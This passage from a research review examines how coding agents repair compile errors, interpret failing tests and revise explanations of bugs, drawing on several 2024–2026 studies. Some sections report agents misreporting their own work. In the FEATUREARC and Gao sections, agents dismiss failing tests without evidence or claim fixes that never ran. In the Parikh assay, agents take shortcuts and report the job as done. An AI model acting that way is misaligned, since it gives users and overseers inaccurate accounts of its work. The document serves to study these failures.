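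| Model and setting | Compiles (of 200) | Correct (of 200) | Correct share of compiling fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single-shot | 146 | 82 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single-shot | 116 | 73 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single-shot | 114 | 68 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, agentic | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, single-shot | 80 | 42 | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, agentic | 74 | 38 | 51% |

GPT-5 got 30 more builds to compile than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but produced only nine more correct fixes. Ranking the two by compile rate alone would greatly overstate GPT-5's lead in correct fixes.

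One of GPT-5's incorrect fixes shows how this happens. OpenSSL's code used an error code called `PROV_R_FAILED_DURING_DERIVATION`, which the compiler reported as undeclared. A comment beside it included the words "the public key was probably a weak key". GPT-5 replaced the undeclared name with `ERR_R_INTERNAL_ERROR`, a generic code that already existed, and the build succeeded. The developers had rewritten the error handling to report a bad key. With GPT-5's version, the program instead sends a misleading alert to the computer at the other end of the connection.

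The compiler could not have caught this, because it checks whether a name exists and has a suitable type, not whether it is the right name. In the `parse_duration` run, replacing `MINUTE_UNIT` with any existing constant of the right type would also have removed the error. Li and colleagues call this pattern shallow substitution. The information needed to avoid it was in the comment, not in the compiler's message.

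The agentic setting helped Claude Sonnet 4, even though it started with less information. It compiled 131 builds instead of 114, and 84 of its fixes were correct instead of 68. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to collect context from across the project and check its work. In one case, the code contained a conditional expression that was missing its "otherwise" part. The single-shot fix turned it into a simpler logical expression, while the agent kept the original structure and added the missing part.

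Qwen3-32B produced 74 compiling fixes as an agent, down from 80 as a single-shot model. Li and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose more through poor searches and failed attempts. But the difference is small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the value of being able to compile, because the agents also had to find the right files, which the single-shot models received at the start.

In the single-shot setting, the same 34 of the 200 builds still failed with all of the best models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Typically, a function's declaration, its definition and the code that called it no longer matched, so a correct repair had to change several files together.

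### How much access to a compiler helps

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, isolated the compiler's effect more directly. They gave 699 small C programming tasks to 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model first had one attempt at each task without a compiler. In a separate condition, it had up to five attempts and received the compiler's error message after each failure.

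The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 92.0% to 99.9%. Most of the improvement came early. For all but the two smallest models, at least 92% of the programs that eventually compiled did so by the third attempt.

On the tasks that improved most, the number of erroneous solutions fell from 948 to 334. The reduction depended on the type of error:

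| Type of error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Undefined reference, such as a call to a missing function | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the reply | 66.5% |
| Code in the wrong language | 43.6% |
| Code mixed with text, so that the program could not extract it | 35.7% |

Kjellberg and colleagues suggest that the first two types improved most because their messages show what to change. A C compiler given a Python program reports a series of syntax errors, none of which indicates that the program is in the wrong language.

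The largest gain was by Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which went from 18.0% to 97.4%, probably by replacing replies that contained little usable code rather than repairing programs. Its first replies had almost no text in common with the reference programs, and it changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second attempts.

Compiler access improved correctness much less than it improved compilation. Kjellberg and colleagues manually checked all 16 models' programs for three tasks, 48 with compiler access and 48 without. With access, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the difference came from programs that now ran and solved part of the task.

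Some build failures in real projects can't be fixed by editing the source code. Zhang and colleagues asked agents running on models from 2025 and earlier to build 148 open-source C and C++ projects from scratch. The most common cause of failure was a missing package or the wrong version of one. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully built 64.1% of the projects when it could read the errors and try again, compared with 37.2% when it had to write all the commands in advance.

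Persistence seems to matter as well. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent three times with GPT-4o, and it averaged 4.8, 6.9 and 8.4 attempts to fix errors per project, with success rates of 45.6%, 54.7% and 58.8%. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but the logs contain clear cases of agents giving up early. In one, the build tool reported that the current directory had no build file. The file was in a subdirectory called `src`, and the agent never looked there.

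### Python, where no compile step catches the error

Python checks a file's syntax when it loads the file, but it reports a missing name or an unsuitable type only when the program reaches the line with the error. An agent working in Python therefore learns about many mistakes only if it runs the lines that contain them.

*Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) extracted Python errors from 3,977 runs by eight agents on SWE-bench Verified, in submissions dated October 2024 to January 2025. Runs with and without errors had almost the same resolve rate (54.6% and 54.4%), but the rate varied with the number of errors. It was 58.6% for runs with one or two errors, 52.1% for six to ten, 37.2% for 11 to 15, and 22.6% for more than 20.

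The slightly higher rate for one or two errors may come from agents that reproduced the reported bug before fixing it, since the log also records a reproduced crash as an error. The decline after ten errors is harder to interpret because the comparison pools all tasks. Difficult tasks probably produce both more errors and more failures, so the figures do not show that the errors caused the failures.

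Chen and colleagues counted how often the same error line appeared more than once in a run. Missing modules, the most frequent error overall, recurred in 14% of 785 cases, so agents usually dealt with them the first time. Syntax errors recurred in 34% of 61 cases, and violations of Django's database rules in 58% of 26. A scaffold can prevent some of these repeats. SWE-agent's editing tool blocks edits that contain syntax errors, which raised SWE-agent's resolve rate by 3%, according to Chen and colleagues.

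After the agents finished, 1,832 runs counted as unresolved. The hidden tests' logs contained a parsing or runtime error in 83% of these runs and only failed assertions in 10%. Some of the errors may come from the tests rather than the patch, as in the pylint task where the hidden tests import a function that the issue never mentions, so the share of failed patches that crashed may be below 83%.

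In Python, the agents had rarely seen the errors that later appeared in the hidden tests. Only 51 of the errors in the test logs matched an error from the same agent's run, though the matching may have missed some. Du and colleagues' results were very different in C, C++ and TypeScript, where most runs that ended with compiler errors had compiled the affected files.

### Newer models

Du and colleagues did not test frontier models, but they expected them to make fewer compiler errors and each repair to cost more. Wynter's experiment from November 2026 offers some evidence, but only about writing code, not repairing it, because the agents had no compiler. After the runs ended, Wynter built the 851 results in which a script had found that the planted violation was gone and the new files were still in place.

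Fifty of the 851 repairs did not compile. These were 34 of the 263 in Rust and 16 of the 305 in C++. All 283 in Java, TypeScript and Python compiled. In the Rust failures, the agents had called functions that did not exist or broken the language's rules for sharing data between threads. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, had the most failures. With the checker's full feedback, 9 of Fable 5.1's 125 repairs did not compile, all in one project. Without that feedback, it made only 56 repairs, all of which compiled.

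Changes that span several projects are harder. *CrossSWE* (November 2026) tested five models on tasks that required coordinated edits to more than one repository. For every model, the most common main cause of failure was inconsistency between the repositories, such as one project calling a function in a form that the other no longer offered. This caused 44.2% of failures for the GPT model and 41.2% for Claude. The category includes mismatches that compile as well as compilation and build failures, so these percentages are upper limits for compiler errors.

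### What a successful build is evidence of

Build success rates depend on how success is defined. Earlier tools for building open-source projects counted a build as successful if it produced any program file. By that measure, Zhang and colleagues' best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built 85.2% of the projects, but only 67.6% when they required every file on a list prepared by experts. The looser measure can count a failed build as a success if it leaves partial results behind, or if a bundled library compiles but the main program does not.

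A build also tests only one configuration. In a Bitcoin case from *ComBench*, the compiler reported that `std::span` was undeclared, and GPT-5 included the standard library's version. Bitcoin had its own version, written to work with an older edition of C++. GPT-5's fix made the failing build succeed, but Li and colleagues warn that it could break other Bitcoin builds.

A failed build can also mislead, because the cause may lie outside the model's code. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal et al., 2026) examined compile failures from three small models whose repaired C functions were compiled in isolation. About 64% of the failures were unrelated to the model's code. Most of these occurred because the rest of the project was missing, and others came from faults in the dataset or the test software. The share was nearly identical for all three models, although the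 largest had almost twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. Compile rates from such a set-up therefore mainly reflect the test conditions rather than the quality of the models' repairs.

When the set-up is sound, a successful build is good evidence that an agent can make names, types and syntax consistent, and the steps before the build show how efficiently the agent did so. But a successful build is weak evidence that the agent understood the program. GPT-5's OpenSSL fix would look efficient in a log, with one error, one edit and a clean build. A reader would see the mistake only by comparing the edit with the comment beside it. The `parse_duration` run also built cleanly at step 5, when the function still returned 90 instead of 5400.

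## How do agents read a failing test?

When the test in the invented `parse_duration` run failed with `expected 5400, got 90`, the agent could blame either the code or the test. In real projects, a test can also fail because a package is missing or a server is unreachable, or it may have been failing before the agent changed anything.

### What settles the question

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Example |
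|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | The task description or documentation requires the value in the test | The task asks for 5400 seconds and the function returns 90 |
| The test is wrong | The task description or documentation requires a different value | The same test, if the task had asked for minutes |
| The environment is broken | The error occurs before the assertion, or disappears after a repair that leaves the code unchanged | The test program cannot load a library |
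| The failure was there before | The same test fails with the same message on the code without the agent's edits | A test of an unrelated date function already failed before step 1 |

The baseline run in the last row is easy to misuse. On a bug-fixing task, the test for the bug is meant to fail on the untouched code. `test_minutes` would have failed before step 1 because the original function returned -1 for minutes, so an agent could truthfully call the failure pre-existing without having fixed the bug. But the earlier message would have shown -1 instead of 90. An agent should therefore compare the messages from both runs, and disregard a pre-existing failure only if the test is unrelated to the requested behaviour.

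Sometimes a failed check is the result an agent is looking for. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) includes a log from django-14349, a bug in how Django validates web addresses that contain line breaks. The agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and when the script printed two lines marked FAIL, the agent correctly took them as confirmation that the bug existed. The script still ended with exit code 0, the code for success, so a parser that looked only at exit codes would have recorded a pass.

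### Did the test run at all?

If the test program crashes before it reaches the assertion, the result doesn't show whether the assertion would hold. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) records such results as UNKNOWN instead of FAIL. These crashes look like environment faults, but the agent's own edit can cause them.

This happened on pytest-5262, where pytest is both the project under repair and the program that runs the tests. An agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B edited a neighbouring function and deleted its return value. pytest calls that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching any of the four selected tests. Gao then undid the two parts of the edit separately. Restoring the return value let the tests run again, and the one for the reported bug failed, as it had on the original code. Undoing only the other part left pytest broken.

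Four runs on a Django issue had a similar problem. In one, an agent using Devstral Small 2 edited a function to use a name that the file never imported. The test program also calls that function at startup, so neither of the requested test suites ran, yet the agent claimed a fix. In the other three runs, agents using Qwen3-Coder also blocked startup but did not claim success. When Gao used the original function during startup only, both tests ran and failed on all four versions, so the crash had been hiding unsuccessful fixes. Two issues are too few to establish how common this is, but they are reason to check whether a supposed environment fault began with an edit.

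Real environment faults can do harm too, if the agent gives up on the relevant tests. On django-11451, one of Ge and colleagues' agents tried to run Django's authentication tests, but the attempts failed first on a missing module and then on the test settings. The agent relied on its own reproduction script instead and submitted a patch that broke authentication for projects with custom user models.

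### When the test is wrong

Agents write many of the tests they run, and some of those tests are wrong. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 existing programs, asked for a test suite for each, and ran the tests on the original programs. Claude Opus 5's tests passed 96.1% of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest of the six, passed 74.1% of the time. Even if an agent wrote a perfect program from such a specification, roughly 4% to 26% of its own tests would therefore fail, depending on the model.

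*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 20,574 real-world sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 repositories and dated September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for breakdowns that the developer had objected to or corrected, and found 16,118. Human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of 200.

In one session, the developer asked for more test cases, and the agent added one for the function `normalizeYear`, assuming a particular rule for moving future years into the previous century. The test failed with `expected '1936' to be '1961'` because the existing function returned 1936 and the agent's test required 1961. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent had misunderstood the function and written a wrong test. This is the most likely explanation, since the developer had asked for tests of existing code. But the published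 extract doesn't specify the rule, and a new test that fails on old code can also reveal a bug. An agent in this situation should look for documentation or other code that uses the function before it changes the test or the function.

Changing a test's expected value is sometimes right. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) tested agents on updating a project's tests after an intended change to its code. In one task, the change altered some HTML output, and three tests failed because they still contained the old text. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all updated these tests correctly. In the log, their edits would look like the bad edit to `test_duration.c`, but here the task had asked for the output to change. All three agents missed a fourth outdated test. Codex, whose log the study examined, found the affected tests by running them, and this one did not fail.

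In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent misjudges whether the test or the code is wrong. They gave their agent 455 tasks, each to write a missing function in a Python project. The agent wrote tests first, then the function, and could revise both for up to ten rounds. The researchers counted the failed tasks in which it had changed correct code to suit a wrong test, or discarded a valid test to suit wrong code.

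| Model | Tasks failed (of 455) | Fixed the wrong side | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 3 | 3.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 2 | 4.76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 185 | 15 | 8.10% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.) In most of the other failures, the code passed the agent's own tests and failed the hidden ones, so the agent had no failing test to misread. Letting the agent revise its tests also helped. When Yu and colleagues froze the first set of tests, the share of tasks solved fell by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 11 for DeepSeek and 2 for Qwen. For these models, correcting bad tests helped more than occasionally losing a good one hurt. The result may not apply to tests that a project's developers wrote, which are more likely to be right.

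Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tests, among other things, whether an agent finds out which side is wrong when a test and the code disagree. Each agent gets a small repository with a right solution, a shortcut that looks finished and a hidden check. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and scaffold through six scenarios, three times each. Most combinations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done in their 12 working runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh gives no separate count for the disagreement between test and code, so the result is only indirect evidence of how agents handle it.

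### Common misreadings

Agents can easily swap the expected and actual values because test tools print them in different orders. The invented `parse_duration` message puts the expected value first, while the `normalizeYear` message puts the actual value first, even though it begins with the word "expected". Python's built-in test library prints only the two values, as in `90 != 5400`, in whatever order the test's author wrote them. An agent that swapped the values in the `parse_duration` message would think the function returned 5400 and should return 90, and would look for a multiplication to remove.

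Another mistake is to read only the first clause of the failure message. Suppose a test checks that `parse_duration` rejects negative durations, and it fails with `expected an error for "-5m", got -300`. An agent that stops at the comma may conclude that an error is the normal result here and move on, even though the message means that the function accepted the bad input.

A missing package can also look like a logic error. If `parse_duration` loads its list of units through an optional package and returns -1 when that package is missing, the test fails with `expected 5400, got -1`, and an agent may start rewriting correct arithmetic. The warning about the package may be many lines higher in the output. But missing packages usually produce a plain import error, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' logs mostly fixed those on the first try.

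An agent can also make the reverse mistake and blame the environment for a fault in the code. In one session studied by Tang and colleagues, a developer pasted build errors from the hosting service Netlify that named specific source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and suggested that Netlify's settings were out of date. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files. Tang and colleagues classed 11.56% of all breakdowns as wrong diagnoses of the project, a category that covers more than misread test results. They attribute 41% of these wrong diagnoses to agents acting before they had gathered enough information.

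### How often agents dismiss a failure

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents finish with a failing test and explain it away. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets a written specification, implements it, runs its own tests and declares the stage finished. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour, but the agent never learns the result. The next stage starts from the agent's own code, including any mistakes. The study tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex and nine other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code. Three language models labelled the logs, and the study used the majority label.

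The agent's last self-test failed in 367 of the 2,630 attempted stages. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of those stages (87.5%).

| Evidence in the log for the dismissal | Dismissals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported: the agent had run the same test on the stage's starting code | 23 | 7.2% |
| Unverified, or contradicted by the log | 298 | 92.8% |

Wang and colleagues labelled unverified and contradicted dismissals separately but published only the supported share, so the paper doesn't show how many agents ignored evidence and how many failed to collect it. The labels seem reliable. The first author judged a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them in 41 of 44 cases.

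Many of the unsupported dismissals may still have been right. Of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, about 166 (45.2%) passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour and about 201 failed them. Agents dismissed the self-test in 321 of the 367 stages. Since only about 201 stages failed, at least 120 of the dismissals came from stages that passed. By the same arithmetic, at least 155 came from stages that failed. Neither number is an exact count of correct or incorrect dismissals, because a stage can pass these hidden tests and still have broken an older feature, or fail them for a reason unrelated to the dismissed test.

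A failing self-test was weak evidence of wrong code in this benchmark. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, those that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests 47.9% of the time, against 52.9% for those that ended on a passing one. The 87.5% is therefore not an error rate. The 7.2% is more damaging, because a baseline run often takes little effort and the agents almost never did one.

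Even a baseline run can mislead in this setting, because from the second stage on, the starting code already contains the agent's earlier work. A test that fails on that code may be failing because of a bug the agent introduced in the previous stage. The failure would then be "pre-existing" but still the agent's fault. It is safer to compare against the repository as it was before the agent's first edit, provided the tested feature existed then.

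Earlier bugs also make a passing self-test a less reliable sign that the code is correct. The agent's last self-test passed in 713 stages that followed a failed stage, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Among stages with a passing last self-test that followed a successful stage, 71.3% passed the hidden tests.

Results like these would mean little if the hidden tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. The first author therefore examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed, looking in each at the first hidden expectation that the code did not meet. All 60 expectations had a basis. Specifications stated 34 explicitly and implied 12, and the other 14 followed from the existing code. The sample excluded stages that came after a failed one, so it supports the fairness of the hidden tests in general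 but is not a direct check of the 713 stages.

### Telling a justified dismissal from a misreading

A dismissal is well supported when the log contains all of the following:

- a run of the same test without the agent's edits, in the same environment
- output from both runs showing that the test reached its assertion, or stopped at the same outside fault, with the same message
- a reason why the test does not concern the requested behaviour
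- a later step that puts the agent's edits back

Ge and colleagues print parts of three logs that differ on these points, all from the task requests-1724, which involves a bug that made uploads crash in a Python library for web requests. One agent ran the tests without its change and found that 13 failed, all because of a web service that the tests depend on. It noted that its change added no new failures and submitted a patch that passed every hidden test. A second agent decided that its method of tracing the bug was flawed, wrote "Regardless, the core fix is clear", and submitted without another check. Its patch passed none of the six tests for the bug and failed 11 of the 56 tests of existing behaviour.

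The third agent read its failures correctly but did not solve the task. It recognised that its change had caused a type error. Two steps later it found the original code back in the file and suspected that `git stash`, a command that sets edits aside, had removed its work. It was still working around the same faulty fix when the run ended at step 50.

A baseline run can also fail before it tests anything. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a log from pytest-10051 in which the agent backed up its edits and restored the original files. A shell error then stopped the command before any test ran, so the output was empty. The agent noticed, restored its patch from the backup and ran the comparison again. A script that searched the log for baseline runs would have counted the first attempt as one, and an agent that took the empty output to mean "no failures" would have blamed its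 own patch for every failure that was already there.

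## Do agents explain bugs correctly and revise wrong explanations?

A failing test shows an agent a symptom, and the agent has to work out the cause. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed 12 professional programmers on 17 debugging tasks in their own code. They describe debugging as a loop in which programmers gather information, update their mental model of the program, and use it to decide where to look next. In its simplest form, each pass tests a hypothesis. The programmer names a possible cause, predicts what a check would show if it were right, runs the check, and keeps or rejects that explanation.

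In the invented `parse_duration` run, at least two faults could explain the message `expected 5400, got 90`. The function may reach the new branch for minutes and return the number unconverted, or it may treat `"90m"` as seconds and never reach that branch. A temporary print statement in the branch would show which, because it would print only if the first explanation were right. The agent that corrected the code skipped this check and changed the branch to `return value * 60;`. That edit also tested the explanation, since the result would still have been 90 if the function never reached the branch.

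### What revision looks like in a log

Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024) built these steps into RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5. The agent moves between three states: understanding the bug, collecting information for a fix, and trying fixes. To leave the first state, it describes the suspected cause using the `express_hypothesis` tool. Another tool, `write_fix`, applies a patch, runs the tests, and undoes the patch if they fail. The agent can then try another patch, collect more information, or call `discard_hypothesis`, which returns it to the first state. A script can therefore find every explicit revision in a RepairAgent log by searching for a discarded hypothesis followed by a new one.

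An agent can explain a bug correctly and still write a patch that fails. For example, it may correctly recognise that `parse_duration` returns minutes but fail the test because it multiplies by 100 instead of 60 to convert them to seconds. RepairAgent called `write_fix` an average of 17 times on bugs it did not fix and 6 times on bugs it fixed, but these counts do not measure how many of its explanations were wrong.

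RepairAgent correctly fixed 164 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J. On a random sample of 100 bugs, it fixed 21 with the three-state design and 14 without it. Without the states, it often proposed a fix before collecting any information. Removing the states also removed all their guidance, so this comparison does not isolate the value of stating a hypothesis. The agent received the exact lines to edit in both conditions, so it had less to explain than a developer would.

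Many scaffolds have no such tools. mini-swe-agent, for example, gives the model only a shell, so a reader has to look for hypotheses in the written reasoning. A prompt can still require the agent to state them. One prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids any edit until the agent has stated the cause as a falsifiable claim about specific lines, and requires a new hypothesis if the evidence contradicts the first.

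Left to themselves, agents may keep their first explanation too long. *DistDebug-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across several machines), reports that agents rarely revised their initial hypotheses. For example, one bug report for ZooKeeper, a coordination service, emphasised "quorum" behaviour, and agents often narrowed their search to the `quorum` subdirectory, although the cause was in a file in the parent directory. Such tasks often lack a quick way to test whether the suspected code is the real cause, so agents may revise more readily on tasks where one command can refute a hypothesis.

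### Reaching the right code and still failing

A wrong explanation can send an agent to the wrong file, but many failed runs reach the right one. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. Their method, TrajEval, compares each run with the reference patch in three stages:

- search: which files the agent opened
- read: which functions appeared in the tools' output
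- edit: which functions the agent changed

For each stage, TrajEval calculates recall, the share of the reference patch's files or functions that the agent reached. It assigns a failed run to the first stage where recall is below 0.5. If recall is at least 0.5 in all three stages, the run goes into a fourth group, "edit quality", for agents that edited the right places but still produced a wrong patch. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in each group for three of the models in SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a benchmark of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

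| Model and benchmark | Search | Read | Edit | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, PolyBench Verified | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

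For the five stronger models, 60–69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified were in the edit-quality group, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. The recall threshold for having reached the right code is lenient, since an agent that edits only one of two necessary functions meets it with a recall of 0.5. But edit quality remained the largest group for these models when Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7.

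The result depends more on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, only 21–33% of the stronger models' failures in SWE-agent were in this group, and many more runs failed to open the right file or read the right function. Kim and colleagues suggest that projects in several languages make files harder to find. Models may also remember fixes from SWE-bench, which would make the right code easier to find there.

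Kim and colleagues then sorted the 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified into themes. The largest, with 39.7%, is the "coherence collapse" of the title, in which an agent reaches the right code and then overwrites its progress or keeps changing direction. It combines two patterns:

- In 97 runs, an earlier edit resembled the reference patch and a later edit replaced or damaged it.
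- In 266 runs, the agent edited a relevant file at least three times without coming close to the reference patch.

Only the first pattern suggests that the agent had the right fix and lost it. Of the 97 earlier edits, five matched the reference patch exactly and passed the hidden tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. Another 25 were close matches. Agents therefore lost a patch known to be correct in 5 of the 914 failures, and may have lost a correct patch in about 30 in total.

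GPT-5's run on django-11848 is an example of the second pattern. The task was to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. GPT-5 edited the right passage twice but never produced a correct fix. Two more edits failed because the text they were supposed to replace had already changed, and the final patch altered only an unrelated file. This case suggests that the edit stage counts changes that the agent later abandoned, so fewer than 60–69% of the failed patches may change the right functions.

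In the second-largest theme (33.0%), the agent edits the right place but gets the logic wrong. On PolyBench Verified, this was slightly more common than coherence collapse (33.9% against 32.3%). A wrong explanation of the bug could lead to either theme, but TrajEval compares only locations and edits, not explanations.

### Checking what agents claim about the code

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' explanations directly. They used mini-swe-agent to run two DeepSeek models (V3.2 and the newer V4.1-Flash) and two Qwen models (3.6-27B and the newer 3.8-27B) on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They chose open-weight models because commercial ones usually hide their full reasoning.

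GPT-5.6 Luna went through the 400 runs step by step and extracted every statement about the task that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out plans, open questions and statements about the agent's own edits. It had to support each claim with an exact quotation. It extracted 76,537 claims, an average of 191 per run. Two of the researchers checked 2,149 of them and found that 93.3% were real claims of the right type.

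A separate agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Luna, then tested each claim. It could read the original repository, run code and consult library documentation, but it could not see the coding agent's patch, the reference patch or the test results. It judged 81.8% of the claims supported, 11.2% refuted and 7.1% undecided. The researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and agreed with 86.3% of the verdicts, which lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. The true share may be higher, because they did not look for false claims that the checking agent missed.

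| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Refuted | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | Reserved tags in the forum software NodeBB should be case-sensitive |
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | The program's configuration loader will validate the new Redis settings |
| What a fix will do | 22.0% | 14.7% | Looking for "connection refused" in an error message is enough to detect an unreachable server |

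(The rates in the table are not adjusted for the checking agent's mistakes. The remaining 2.3% of claims described where the existing code fell short of the task.)

The rows may differ because SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, so an agent can often copy a requirement from the task. It has to infer how existing code behaves from the parts it has read, and a claim about a fix is a prediction about code that does not exist yet. Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to something nonexistent or to the wrong object, while 53.3% named the right object but misdescribed it.

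The NodeBB claim began as a guess about whether the tags should be case-sensitive. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote "Probably exact" in its reasoning. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so with the agent's patch, an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Testing one tag in capitals would have shown that the guess was wrong.

### False claims and failed patches

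The number of false claims in a run is a weak predictor of whether it will fail. At least one false claim appeared in 96.7% of successful runs. Failed runs contained more (25.2 on average, against 17.9), mainly because they contained more claims overall. In a within-task comparison on the 38 tasks that only some models solved, the error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher in failed runs, but the difference was not statistically significant. In each model family, the newer model solved more tasks than its predecessor but also made more false claims.

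Some false claims do no harm because the agent corrects them. Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but dropped the assumption when its own check failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 guessed which function to call, then found the right one in the existing tests a step later. Other false claims are harmless because the patch does not depend on them. Wang and colleagues do not count how often either happened.

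To find the claims that mattered, they started from the 188 failed patches. For each, a researcher worked out which further edits would make the patch pass and searched the reasoning for false claims behind the defects. They found at least one in 127 runs (67.6%), and 182 in total. They then replayed each run to the point just before submission and inserted a message that corrected one claim:

| Result of correcting one claim | Replays (of 182) |
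|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 (89.0%) |
| The patch passed more hidden tests | 34 (18.7%) |
| The patch passed all hidden tests | 21 (11.5%) |

Most patches still failed, because they had other defects or because the hidden tests did not cover the behaviour the agent had just repaired. Correcting all the linked claims in a run at once fixed 22 of the 188 failed runs.

The replays show that agents can usually repair a defect once they have the right fact. This is slightly different from Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the false claims caused the defects. A correction also points the agent to the part of the patch that needs attention. Some of the 162 repairs might have followed from just a general request to recheck that part, which the study did not test.

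### Do better explanations produce better fixes?

In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) used a program called Forecast to add a diagnosis of the failure to the issue before agents started work. Their November 2026 experiment covered the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, five repair agents and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B. Each agent attempted every task with and without the diagnosis.

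Forecast does not use a language model. It runs the failing tests and related passing tests, and records which functions the program calls, which conditions are true and how values move through the code. It then looks for features that separate the failing runs of the program from the passing ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

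For a condition that might indicate the failure, *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of failing observations in which it is true and not true, and *FP* and *TN* are the same counts for passing observations. Suppose the condition `unit == MINUTE_UNIT` is true in the one failing test of `parse_duration` and in none of four passing tests. Its score is 4/√16 = 1. If it is also true in one passing test, the score falls to 3/√24, or about 0.61. Forecast lists up to ten high-scoring features in the order they occur and presents them as a chain of causes of the failure.

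Adding the diagnosis raised the five agents' average resolve rate from 48.5% to 70.9% with Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% with Qwen3.5. All ten combinations of agent and model improved significantly. To find out why, Smytzek and colleagues varied the added text for two agents using Qwen3.5. The table gives the number of tasks resolved out of 300.

| Information added to the issue | mini-swe-agent | RepairAgent |
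|---|---|---|
| None (average of three runs) | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| The full diagnosis (average of three runs) | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| The diagnosis of a different issue | 119 | 54 |
| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations of the causes | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| The full diagnosis and the test output | 234 | not tested |

The locations alone provided about a tenth of the benefit, which fits the finding that many agents edit the right functions and still fail. Most of the benefit came from information, presented in the right order, about how the failing run differed from the passing ones.

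The diagnosis comes from the developers' tests, however, and three of the five agents could not otherwise see those tests. For mini-swe-agent, the test output alone produced 40% of the improvement. RepairAgent is a better check on this problem because it could run the developers' tests in both conditions, and it improved the most, from 44.3% to 89.3% with Haiku 4.5. (Its rates are not comparable with those of agents that work without the tests.)

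The experiment is strong evidence that relevant information about a failure causes better fixes, at least for these two models, which ran without extended reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of full causal explanations, because Smytzek and colleagues did not verify that each item in a chain causes the next. When they inspected two samples of 50 resolved tasks, about half of the chains contained nothing close to the fault. The agent may therefore be using the diagnosis as a set of clues to build its own explanation. They also did not test misleading diagnoses of the right failure, which are the kind of error an agent is most likely to make itself.

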